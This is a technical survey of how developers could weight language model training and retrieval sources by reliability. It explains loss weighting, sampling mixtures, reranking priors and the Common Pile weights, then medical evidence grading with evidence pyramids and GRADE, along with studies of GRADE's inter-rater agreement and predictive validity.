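# Grading source reliability for language model training and retrieval

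## What it means to weight text by reliability

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by predicting the next token across a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens. Much of that text comes from the web, and its reliability, meaning how often its factual claims are true, varies widely. The corpus includes encyclopedias and medical journals alongside advertising, forum gossip and old books whose science has since been overturned. Many models also look up documents when they answer a question, and these often come from the web too.

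Language model developers already decide how much each document or source counts when they leave out some documents, repeat others, and rank search results. The weight of a document or source is how much it counts as a result of these choices. Medical researchers have spent decades developing formal schemes for grading evidence, but language model developers have no equivalent for the text they use in training and retrieval.

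### Weights in training

During pretraining the model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that this token becomes more probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a document d gives p(d), the probability the model assigns to the whole document. The penalty for that document is −log p(d), which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the document becomes less probable to the model. Training tries to make the sum of these penalties, the loss, as small as possible. A weight enters as a factor in front of each penalty:

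Loss = sum over all documents of w(d) × (−log p(d))

*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) gives the same formula with a separate weight for each token. Giving every token in a document the same weight produces the version above. If w(d) = 2, errors on that document count double. Setting w(d) = 0 effectively excludes the document, which is why *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats data selection as a hard form of reweighting.

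The other common method changes how often training draws on a source and leaves the loss formula alone. Suppose a source holds 2% of the tokens in a corpus, and a developer samples it three times for every pass through the rest. Its 2 parts become 6 while the other 98 stay the same, so its share rises to 6/104, or about 5.8%. The rest of the corpus falls from 98% to 94.2% of the total, and a source that held 10% now holds 9.6%. When the number of training tokens is fixed, a source can gain weight only if others lose it. In the loss formula, the same change is a weight of 3 on the favoured source and 1 elsewhere, or about 2.88 and 0.96 after dividing by 1.04 to keep the average weight at one.

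*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training mixture as a list of sampling probabilities, one per domain, that add up to one. A domain is often a source. One common default is proportional sampling, where each source's probability is proportional to its size. The training run behind *OPEN-1B* (2026) weighted each source by its size on disk and used no document twice. That run still favored some documents over others, because its web text had already been filtered by quality classifiers, small models that score documents so that only the top-scoring ones are kept.

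Developers can give a source more weight in training by increasing its loss weight or by sampling it more often. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that tripling the loss weight has the same effect as tripling the samples if the model processes the entire corpus before each update. In practice, models update after every small random batch, and the two methods have different effects. A rare source with a large loss weight appears seldom but changes the parameters a lot when it does, while frequent sampling gives a steadier signal. In the paper's translation experiments, sampling scarce Romanian text more often led to faster learning but also to more overfitting, where a model fits the repeated examples at the expense of new ones.

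In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge text to one part mathematics. Doubling the loss weight on the mathematics, without changing the sampled text, raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 27.7% to 38.6% and the score on a broad set of exam questions from 31.4% to 32.3%. A source can therefore be weighted in two ways, by how much of its text the model processes and by how strongly errors on that text change the parameters. Anyone who wanted to weight by reliability would have to decide which of these a grade should control.

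Weighting matters for truth partly because training doesn't pick out true statements by itself. If a corpus answers one question in two incompatible ways, and nothing in the preceding text distinguishes the two kinds of document, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. For example, if three equally weighted documents have the right answer and seven have the wrong one, the best-fitting model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. Tripling the weight of the three raises that probability to 9/16, or about 56%.

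Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how far small models depart from the frequencies in their training data. He trained them from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, where copying the frequencies would have given 50%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, this advantage vanished in nearly every test, and the model's preference depended on frequency. With the false rule in 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. These models are much smaller than commercial ones and most of the tests used artificial mathematics, so the percentages should not be applied to real systems. The pattern is still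 worrying for web text, because a popular medical myth repeated in the same form on thousands of pages resembles the consistent rule more than random error.

### Weights in retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software fetches documents for a question and places them in the model's prompt. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe the standard system as a database, a language model and a retriever that chooses the documents most similar to the question, regardless of who wrote them. Working systems have more stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven, from indexing the documents to showing sources beside the answer. For weighting, the steps that matter are fetching, ranking and reading the documents.

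To fetch candidate passages, often a few hundred, the system compares the question with an index of the documents. A weight at this step determines which sources the search consults. Hwang and colleagues' system checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found a set number with relevant material.

A retrieval system ranks the candidate documents and keeps only the top few. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability prior, a number assigned to its type of source without examining the particular claim. Their prior is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.50 for blogs, so a blog post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40 and ranks below a journal article with a similarity of 0.45, which scores 0.43. They assumed these priors rather than estimating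 them from data. Because ranking can only reorder documents that have already been fetched, they fetch three times as many as they intend to keep.

At the read step, the model receives the question and the surviving documents and writes its answer. A weight can be a label at this step. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) marks each retrieved document with its credibility and uses worked explanations to teach the model to take the marks into account. A weight can also count toward a vote. Hwang and colleagues have the model answer once from each chosen source, add up the reliability weights behind each distinct answer, and return the answer with the largest total, so one source with a weight of 5 would outvote three sources with a weight of 1 each.

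Retrieval weights are much easier to correct than pretraining weights. A developer who learns that a journal has retracted a paper can change the paper's rank the same day, but the effect of a pretraining weight stays in the model until further training alters it.

### What a rating attaches to

"Reliable" can describe a claim, a document or a source. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) separates work that rates single claims, articles, users and media outlets, and the last two are both sources. Medicine adds a fourth unit, the body of evidence, which is all the research on one question.

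An individual claim is true or false, but a document contains many claims and a source contains many documents, so their ratings are averages and are a poor guide to any single claim or document. For example, if 90% of a source's factual statements are true, its articles typically contain ten such statements, and errors occur independently, only about 35% of those articles will be free of errors. Raters also differ in what they count as one source. Hwang and colleagues include anything from a single social media account to a news website, and a single rating for a large website would cover both its science desk and its sponsored posts.

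A body of evidence differs from all of these because no one document contains it. Medical reviewers use a scheme called GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Oral Structural and Functional Impairment in Relation to Depressive Outcomes*, a review that uses GRADE, rates the quality of each study separately and calls the two kinds of judgment "related but not interchangeable". For example, if five careful studies contradict one another, each may deserve a good rating while the answer to their shared question remains uncertain.

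Medicine's GRADE ratings are difficult to adapt to language models because each rating applies to a conclusion drawn from many documents, while training and most retrieval systems assign weights to documents or sources.

### Reliability, quality, usefulness and safety

Developers use "quality" to mean several things about text, most of which are different from reliability. One is how well the text is written, but a technician's terse notes may be badly written and entirely correct, and a well-written novel makes almost no factual claims.

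*DeepStress* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for information, generates artificial documents and sets three attributes separately: whether the page looks credible from its style, structure and web address, whether it is relevant to the query, and whether its claims are correct. It can therefore produce a polished, relevant page full of severe errors, which scores based on appearance cannot catch. The trust score in *DataRecycle* (2026), for instance, combines the number of citations, the density of names and figures, and the neutrality of the tone. *DataRecycle* states that the score is not a calibrated probability that a claim is correct, and a careful fraud could do well on every component.

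Usefulness and safety are also different from reliability. Text is useful to a developer if training on it raises the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which it can do by teaching vocabulary, reasoning patterns or the format of the questions. Safety is about harm. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, list the removal of noisy, toxic and private text as separate jobs for small classifiers. None of these jobs involves checking whether the text is true. A leaked home address may be accurate, and an abusive forum thread may contain the correct fix for a software fault.

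### How the Common Pile's makers set its weights

The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text from 30 sources, is a good example of current practice because its makers published their source weights. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) wanted to show that developers can train competitive models without unlicensed text. They expected mixing the sources in proportion to size to work badly, partly because much of the collection is US patents, whose repetitive wording is unlike ordinary prose.

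Kandpal and colleagues first tested each source that was large enough to fill 28 billion tokens with fewer than four repeats. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that source alone for 28 billion tokens, then scored it on "early signal" tasks, benchmarks that reveal differences between small models early in training. The tasks cover school science, exam questions and everyday common sense. The researchers then set the weights by judgment, giving more weight to sources that had scored well and less to those that had scored badly, with a limit of about six repeats over a one-trillion-token run. They assumed that the smaller sources were of high quality and gave them six repeats as well. An automatic method for choosing the weights did no better than their own choices.

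| Source | Share of filtered text | Passes in training | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| peS2o (research papers) | 9.9% | 6 | 27.4% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 4.9% | 6 | 13.5% |
| Wikimedia (Wikipedia and related sites) | 3.1% | 6 | 8.6% |
| US patents | 36.0% | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| PubMed Central (medical articles) | 8.0% | 1 | 3.7% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.3% | 6 | 0.8% |

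In the last two rows, the procedure assigns six passes through training to each chat message about the Ubuntu operating system and one pass to each article from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. The chat logs come to roughly 1.3 billion tokens, far too few for the test, so their six repeats rest on the assumption about small sources. The mixture still contains plenty of medical research, because peS2o, which has the largest share of the mixture, includes more than two million medical papers. But nobody set these numbers by comparing how often journal articles and chat messages are right.

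The filters that Kandpal and colleagues applied beforehand dealt with language, text quality, scanning errors, toxicity, personal information and duplicates, but they did not check whether the text was true either. The benchmarks give some indirect measure of truth, since a model that had learned false science should get science questions wrong, but the signal is faint at this scale. Guessing gets 25% on the exam questions, which offer four options. When the team trained models of the same size on eight versions of whole corpora, the scores ran from 26.3% to 29.5%. A source could be wrong about many things without visibly affecting scores like these, particularly on subjects the questions do not cover.

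The procedure measured usefulness, which was reasonable for its purpose, but it didn't measure truth. A formal grading scheme like those used in medicine might do so. Its grades would have to track truth better than benchmark scores do, and someone would then have to convert each grade into a number to replace w(d).

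## How evidence pyramids and GRADE produce a rating

Medicine has two main kinds of scheme for grading evidence. An evidence pyramid ranks studies by their design, so a reader who knows a study's design can grade it in seconds. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) takes far more work because, for each outcome, such as deaths or pain, reviewers have to judge all the studies on a question together.

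### Evidence pyramids

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination introduced the first evidence hierarchies in 1979, and David Sackett developed them into a pyramid in 1989, according to *Levels of Evidence, Quality Assessment, and Risk of Bias*. Most versions put laboratory research at the bottom, along with case series, which describe patients who all had the same treatment. Case–control studies come next. They look back at the treatment of people with and without some outcome. Cohort studies follow treated and untreated people forward in time. Randomised trials rank above these observational studies, and systematic reviews and meta-analyses are at the top. Systematic reviews search for all the studies on a question, and meta-analyses combine their results into one estimate.

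Randomised trials rank above observational studies because observational studies are more prone to confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something besides the treatment. People who choose to take vitamins may also smoke less and earn more, so they could live longer even if the vitamins do nothing. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for those they haven't. If chance decides who gets the vitamins, the groups will be alike on average in every respect, including ones that nobody measured.

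Reviews rank above single trials because, as *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* explains, combining studies gives a more precise estimate. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, each trial is weighted by 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of the random error in the trial's result. The standard error of the pooled result is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. For example, four trials with standard errors of 4 points have weights of 1/16 each, for a total of 1/4, so pooling them halves the standard error to 2 points. Pooling does not reduce a bias that all four trials share. If poor methods inflate every result by 3 points, the pooled result will also be 3 points too high. Because the weights depend only on precision, a large, badly run trial can also outweigh a small, careful one.

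The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine publishes a widely used version with numbered levels, which it revised in 2011. When the question is whether a treatment helps, level 1 is a systematic review of randomised trials, and level 2 is a single randomised trial or an observational study with a dramatic effect. Controlled cohort studies without random assignment are level 3, case series and case–control studies are level 4, and reasoning from biological mechanisms is level 5. The order depends on the question, so when the question is how common a disease is, level 1 is a current local survey of a random sample, because a randomised trial would not answer it.

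Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council has a similar scale with a strict rule for reviews. *Effectiveness of Pilates exercise in treating people with chronic low back pain* uses a modified version of the scale and rates a review of mixed study designs only as high as its weakest design. Adding one case series to a review of nine randomised trials would lower it from level I to level IV.

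Pyramids are quick to use because they need little information, but even a study's design can be difficult to identify. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023) warn in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* that labels such as "cohort" are too ambiguous to place non-randomised studies accurately in a hierarchy.

In *New evidence pyramid*, Murad, Asi and colleagues (2016) argued that study design alone is a poor guide to the quality of evidence, and proposed two changes to the pyramid. One change was to make the borders between designs wavy, because flaws or strengths in a body of evidence can move it below or above its usual place. Their examples include a meta-analysis of five randomised trials of strict blood sugar control in hospital patients. The relative risk of death (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) was 0.95. The 95% confidence interval,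 a range in which the true value plausibly lies, ran from 0.72 to 1.25, so strict control might reduce deaths by 28% or increase them by 25%. In most of the trials, the investigators also hadn't properly concealed who would get which treatment. A pyramid places this evidence at the top, but Murad and colleagues concluded that it did not deserve a high rating. They were far more confident about hip replacement for disabling arthritis, which no randomised trial had tested.

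They also took systematic reviews off the top of the pyramid and redrew them as a lens for viewing the studies below. Their example is a meta-analysis of 112 case series on patients with a torn aorta. The death rate was 9% after repair from inside the vessel, 19% after open surgery and 46% without an operation. Doctors may have decided against operating on the patients who were closest to death, and pooling 112 series would not remove that bias. The American Heart Association nevertheless gave evidence from meta-analyses its top level, A. When researchers rated such evidence again with GRADE, the rating could be anything from high to very low.

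Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assigned a reliability prior to each type of source. These priors have the same weakness as an evidence pyramid, because every peer-reviewed paper gets the same number, however good or bad its methods.

### The question and the threshold

GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people who saw shortcomings in existing grading systems. More than 120 organisations now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. As it grew, its instructions became spread over 20 years of papers. In 2025 Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's originators, and his colleagues restated the essentials as Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ*. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) describes the earlier guidance as poorly organised and partly out of date. *Core GRADE unpacked* (Iorio, 2026) adds that the guidance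 had become difficult to use as it grew more complex.

Reviewers begin by specifying the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains this structure in detail. Reviewers rate the evidence for each important outcome separately, including harms, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain and low-certainty evidence that it causes strokes.

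Reviewers next choose a threshold, because certainty in GRADE means confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two options. The null is the point of no difference between treatments, and the minimal important difference (MID) is the smallest change that patients would consider important. Reviewers set the MID in absolute terms, since halving a risk prevents 10 events per 1,000 people if the risk was 2%, but 200 per 1,000 if it was 40%. If the pooled estimate exceeds the MID, reviewers rate their certainty that the effect is important. If it falls short, they rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect, and that certainty can be high.

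The choice of threshold can change the grade. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the pooled result was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval favors the drugs, so reviewers who only want to know whether they reduce deaths would not lower the rating for imprecision. Reviewers who set a minimal important difference (MID) of 10 deaths per 1,000 would lower it, because the interval includes both important and unimportant effects, but they would not if they set the MID at 5. The trials are the same in each case, and the rating changes because of a value judgment about how small a benefit still matters.

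### Where the rating starts and why it falls

GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that observational studies start lower because confounding may remain after researchers have adjusted for everything they measured. It makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 went to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. This almost never happens to people who have not had a colonoscopy, so the study gives a trustworthy estimate without a comparison group.

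Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one level each: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias.

Risk of bias is the possibility that flaws in the studies' methods pushed the results away from the truth. For example, patients may have known which treatment they were getting when they reported their pain. Reviewers label each study as low or high risk, but they have no agreed rule for how many flaws make a study high risk. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews in which the threshold was one, two and three flaws, respectively. Reviewers usually lower the rating if high-risk studies carry more than roughly 55% to 65% of the weight in the pooled result.

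When studies with a low risk of bias contribute a substantial share of the evidence, reviewers compare their results with those of high-risk studies. In low-risk pneumonia trials, corticosteroids shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, compared with 4.4 days in high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. Results were closer in trials of colostrum (the first milk after birth) for premature babies. Babies who received it reached full feeding 4.2 days sooner in the low-risk trials and 3.5 days sooner in the high-risk ones, so the reviewers used all the trials and again did not lower the rating. A flawed study can therefore keep its full weight or lose all of it, depending on whether its results match those of sound studies. A fixed reliability weight does not allow this, because it discounts a source before anyone has compared its claims with those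 of other sources.

Inconsistency means that results differ between studies and reviewers cannot explain why. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two invented sets of four trials. In the first set, the relative risks range from 0.71 to 0.76, and the pooled result is 0.73. In the second, they are 0.44, 0.45, 1.17 and 1.25, and the pooled result is almost the same, at 0.74. But two trials in the second set show a large benefit and two show harm, and the confidence intervals of the two pairs do not overlap. Reviewers would therefore lower the rating for the second set only.

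The I² statistic estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences rather than chance. It is 0% for the consistent set and 93% for the inconsistent one. A high I² does not always require a lower rating. Thirteen studies of pain relief after knee replacement had an I² of 95%, but twelve of them favoured the treatment, so reviewers who only wanted to know whether it worked could accept the disagreement. With an MID of 10 points on a 100-point pain scale, five studies fell short and eight reached or passed it, so reviewers who wanted to know whether the relief was important would have to lower the rating.

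Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies available to answer it. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of antibody drugs for covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. The protein that the antibodies bind to then changed in the omicron variant, and laboratory tests found that the drugs neutralised the virus much less effectively. No trial had tested them against the new variants, so the WHO panel treated the original trials as very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. The original papers were still accurate, but a reliability rating fixed at publication would not have shown that they no longer answered the question doctors were asking.

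Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance, and its usual sign is a confidence interval that crosses the threshold. In one review of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. With an MID of 10 per 1,000, that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues would therefore lower the rating by two levels, from high to low, for imprecision alone. They also advise caution when small trials show a very large effect, even if the interval does not cross the threshold, because later studies often fail to reproduce such results.

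Publication bias arises when studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers can seldom see the missing studies, so they have to look for signs of them, such as a body of evidence made up entirely of small, industry-funded trials, or a group of small trials with very favourable results and no small trials with unfavourable ones.

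### Reasons for rating up

Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence if its methods are sound and its effect is large. Guyatt and colleagues suggest raising it one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because modelling suggests that confounding alone is unlikely to produce such large effects. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high among babies who slept on their fronts as among those who slept on their backs. An effect this large would raise the rating from low to moderate.

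A dose-response gradient, where the effect grows with the dose, can also justify a higher rating, though it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The GRADE Working Group also allows rating up when the remaining biases would probably have made the effect look smaller than it is. Core GRADE does not include this reason, but reviewers can still decide not to rate down when a bias would have worked against the finding.

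### What Core GRADE simplifies

Core GRADE covers only comparisons between one treatment and one alternative. It leaves out network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, including some that no trial has compared directly. Guyatt and colleagues also dropped earlier guidance's thresholds for moderate and large effects because users had found them difficult and, in the authors' view, gained little from them. Reviewers can sort studies into just two groups for risk of bias, and they need not consider lowering a rating twice for inconsistency, which Guyatt and colleagues have rarely found necessary.

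GRADE is set out in the new GRADE Book as well as in these papers. Cochrane (2025), an organisation that produces systematic reviews, describes the book as the working group's official source and reports that it makes major changes based on decision thresholds. Anyone who borrowed GRADE for another purpose would need to specify which version they were using.

### A worked rating

*Core GRADE 4* includes an example about whether adding the antibiotic azithromycin to a deep cleaning of the teeth treats chronic periodontitis, a gum disease, better than the cleaning alone. The outcome, measured within three months of treatment, is the percentage of places on the gums that bleed when a dentist probes them.

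Four randomised trials measured the antibiotic's effect on bleeding, and only one had a low risk of bias. That trial enrolled 28 patients and carried 15% of the weight in the pooled result. It found bleeding 5.43 percentage points higher with the antibiotic (interval from 8.96 lower to 19.82 higher). Pooling all four trials gave a result 6.65 points lower with the antibiotic (interval from 10.41 lower to 2.89 lower).

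Guyatt and colleagues use these trials to illustrate risk of bias but do not give a final rating. We can complete the rating by assuming that reviewers set the MID at 5 percentage points, the three high-risk trials agree with one another, the patients and treatments match the question, and nothing suggests missing trials.

| Step | What the reviewers find | Decision | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
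| Starting level | All four studies are randomised trials | Start at high | High |
| Risk of bias | High-risk trials carry 85% of the weight | Down one level | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | The small trial points the other way, but its wide interval includes the pooled result | No change | Moderate |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments and outcome match the question | No change | Moderate |
| Imprecision | The pooled interval crosses the MID of 5 points | Down one level | Low |
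| Publication bias | Nothing suggests missing trials | No change | Low |

The pooled estimate of 6.65 points exceeds the MID, so the reviewers are rating their certainty that the benefit is important. GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty. The reviewers would write that azithromycin "may" have an important benefit if their certainty is low, and that it "likely" has one if their certainty is moderate. If their certainty is high, they would state the benefit without a qualifier.

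### Certainty and recommendations

Guideline panels decide whether to recommend a treatment in a separate step from the certainty rating. They consider the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and practical matters such as cost. Their recommendations can be strong or conditional, for or against the treatment. A panel could be highly certain that a cancer drug both prolongs life and has serious side effects, yet find it hard to decide whether to recommend it.

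Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advises panels to reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances. A recommendation can therefore be strong even when the evidence is uncertain. The WHO panel, for example, recommended strongly against antibody drugs when its only trial evidence was very indirect. A developer who gave extra weight to every medical claim behind a strong recommendation would be confusing the strength of the recommendation with the certainty of the evidence.

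### What GRADE does not rate

GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome, never a journal, a website or a single paper. In the periodontitis example, the low rating applies to the conclusion about bleeding gums within three months, not to the four papers, one of which had a low risk of bias. If the trials had also recorded tooth loss, that outcome would need its own rating.

The same papers can also support different ratings for different questions. Five randomised trials compared warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with a placebo, and found about three times as much bleeding with warfarin. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review that used these trials to estimate bleeding risk for dialysis patients with mechanical heart valves, who have to take such drugs for years. The reviewers lowered the rating to moderate for indirectness, because the trials had enrolled other kinds of patients.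 That reduction would not apply to a question about the kinds of patients in the trials.

Even within a single study, the risk of bias can differ between outcomes. If the researchers who record the results know which treatment each patient received, their judgments about quality of life may be biased, but they are unlikely to be wrong about who died. To attach GRADE ratings to documents in a corpus, a developer would first have to decide which questions each document helps to answer.

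## Where evidence ratings fail

A developer can turn grades into weights only if raters agree on them and conclusions with higher grades hold up more often. Researchers have tested GRADE on both points. Philosophers have also questioned whether anyone should rank evidence by type at all.

### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same grade, but a high percentage can mean very little. Suppose two raters each call 80% of cases low and 20% moderate, and hand out these grades at random. They will still agree in 68% of cases, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The kappa statistic (κ) removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

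κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the same raters read the evidence and agreed in 84% of cases, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a common scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) applied GRADE to three systematic reviews from the researchers' own centre. The reviews covered bronchiolitis (a lung infection in infants), torn rotator cuffs (the tendons around the shoulder) and pain after hip fractures. Two reviewers independently graded each outcome. All the reviewers had read the guidance and had substantial experience or training in systematic reviews. They judged four of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating, leaving out publication bias,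 and then gave an overall grade.

| | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Rotator cuff (24 assessments) | Hip fracture (36 assessments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | κ = 0.41 | 33% agreement | κ = 0.06 |
| Consistency | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.37 | κ = 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% agreement | 100% agreement | 100% agreement |
| Precision | κ = 0.18 | κ = 0.19 | κ = 0.21 |
| Overall grade | κ = 0.44 | 58% agreement | κ = 0.18 |

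The table gives percentage agreement where at least one reviewer rated every case the same, because kappa is uninformative there. The 58% agreement for rotator cuffs is no better than chance, as kappa defines it. One reviewer gave all 24 cases the same overall grade, so the pair agreed only when the other reviewer also chose that grade.

Agreement on precision was low in all three reviews, although the lowest kappa was for risk of bias in the hip fracture review. Some outcomes had no meta-analysis, so there was no pooled confidence interval to compare with a threshold. In some fields, nobody had established how large an effect has to be to matter. The reviewers were also unsure which rules applied when a narrow interval showed no difference between treatments.

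Reviewers had trouble rating risk of bias mainly in studies that had not assigned patients at random. They scored cohort studies from 0 to 9 on a standard checklist, then had to convert a spread of scores into high, medium or low risk without set cutoffs. They also disagreed about the lowest grades, because some thought a single study was enough for a grade of "low" and kept "very low" for questions with no evidence. They had less trouble rating consistency when there was a meta-analysis, because they could start from the I² statistic. They generally treated values above 50% as inconsistent and below 20% as consistent.

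*Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern in two other reviews. The instructions seemed adequate when reviewers could pool randomised trials in a meta-analysis, but experienced reviewers differed greatly when the evidence mixed trials with observational studies, when studies measured an outcome in different ways, or when the treatments seemed to work equally well. Core GRADE now tells reviewers to choose a threshold at the start, which should remove one source of disagreement, but it appeared more than a decade after these tests.

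*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports a more favourable result. After two training exercises, ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, using GRADE raised the score from 0.31 to 0.66 for the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 for the working group members. Discussing the case and agreeing on a joint rating did not improve reliability further.

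These scores are for two raters, and they rise to 0.74–0.80 for three and 0.79–0.84 for four. That increase fits the standard formula for averaging several raters, which suggests that a single rater would score only about 0.5 to 0.55. The study is still good evidence that GRADE's steps make raters more consistent than intuition does. It does not show how much the training contributed, because every participant had it.

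*Effect of standardized training* (2017) tested training on a different tool, the checklist that Cochrane reviewers use to find flaws in single trials. Kappas were between 0.00 and 0.38 for pairs of inexperienced raters with minimal training, and between 0.93 and 1.00 for pairs with standardised training. Training can therefore produce near-perfect agreement on well-defined questions, such as whether a trial concealed who would get which treatment. But raters who agree can still be wrong. A team that learned to mark every vaguely reported trial as high risk would agree perfectly, even if most of those trials were sound.

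### Whether grades predict later results

If reviewers are highly certain of an effect, new trials should seldom change the estimate. A grade's predictive validity is how well it forecasts this stability.

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues, 2015) tested the version of GRADE used by the Evidence-based Practice Centers, which produce systematic reviews for the US government. Some of the researchers had helped write that version's guidance, and two belonged to the GRADE Working Group. They took 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reports. Each body of evidence had more than eight randomised trials and a final grade of high. They put the trials in order of publication and cut each series short, for example after the first four or six trials, to recreate what reviewers would have known at the time.

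This produced 160 earlier bodies of evidence. Thirteen professional reviewers graded them, two to each, without knowing the final results. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, at 0.56. The researchers counted an early estimate as stable if it matched the final one in statistical significance and was similar in size, and they tried three definitions of "similar".

Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% of high-grade estimates remained stable, depending on the definition of stability. The 208 experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86%. Of the estimates with the lowest grade, 54% remained stable under the strictest definition, compared with the 33% at most that the experts had expected. Results for moderate grades matched expectations. The figure for high grades is imprecise because only 17 of the 160 bodies of evidence received one. Three more stable estimates would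 have raised it from 71% to 88%.

The researchers distinguish two ways a grade can fail. Poor calibration means the percentages attached to the grades are wrong. Replacing the percentages can correct this, and Gartlehner and colleagues found that calibration became satisfactory under two of their definitions when they used the ends of the experts' ranges closest to the results. Poor discrimination means the grades do not separate estimates that will last from those that will change. New percentages cannot correct this as long as the grades stay in the same order.

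The concordance index, or C index, measures discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one stable and one unstable estimate and asks which had the higher grade:

C = (pairs where the stable estimate has the higher grade + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

For example, suppose two estimates proved stable, one graded high and one graded low, and a third, also graded low, proved unstable. The first stable estimate has a higher grade than the unstable one and the second has the same grade, so C is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.75. Random grades would give an average C of 0.5. Gartlehner and colleagues got 0.57, 0.56 and 0.58 under their three definitions, with lower confidence limits of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.50. Having only four grades produces many ties, which pull C towards 0.5, but a developer who used the grades as weights would have the same ties.

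The sample included only evidence that eventually earned a high grade, so it left out questions on which the evidence stayed thin or contradictory. Early evidence with a low grade is probably more stable in this sample than elsewhere, which would make the grades look less informative than they are. The early trials also remained in the final pooled estimate, which keeps the early and final estimates close whatever the grade. An estimate can also stay stable for years and still be wrong if the trials behind it share a bias.

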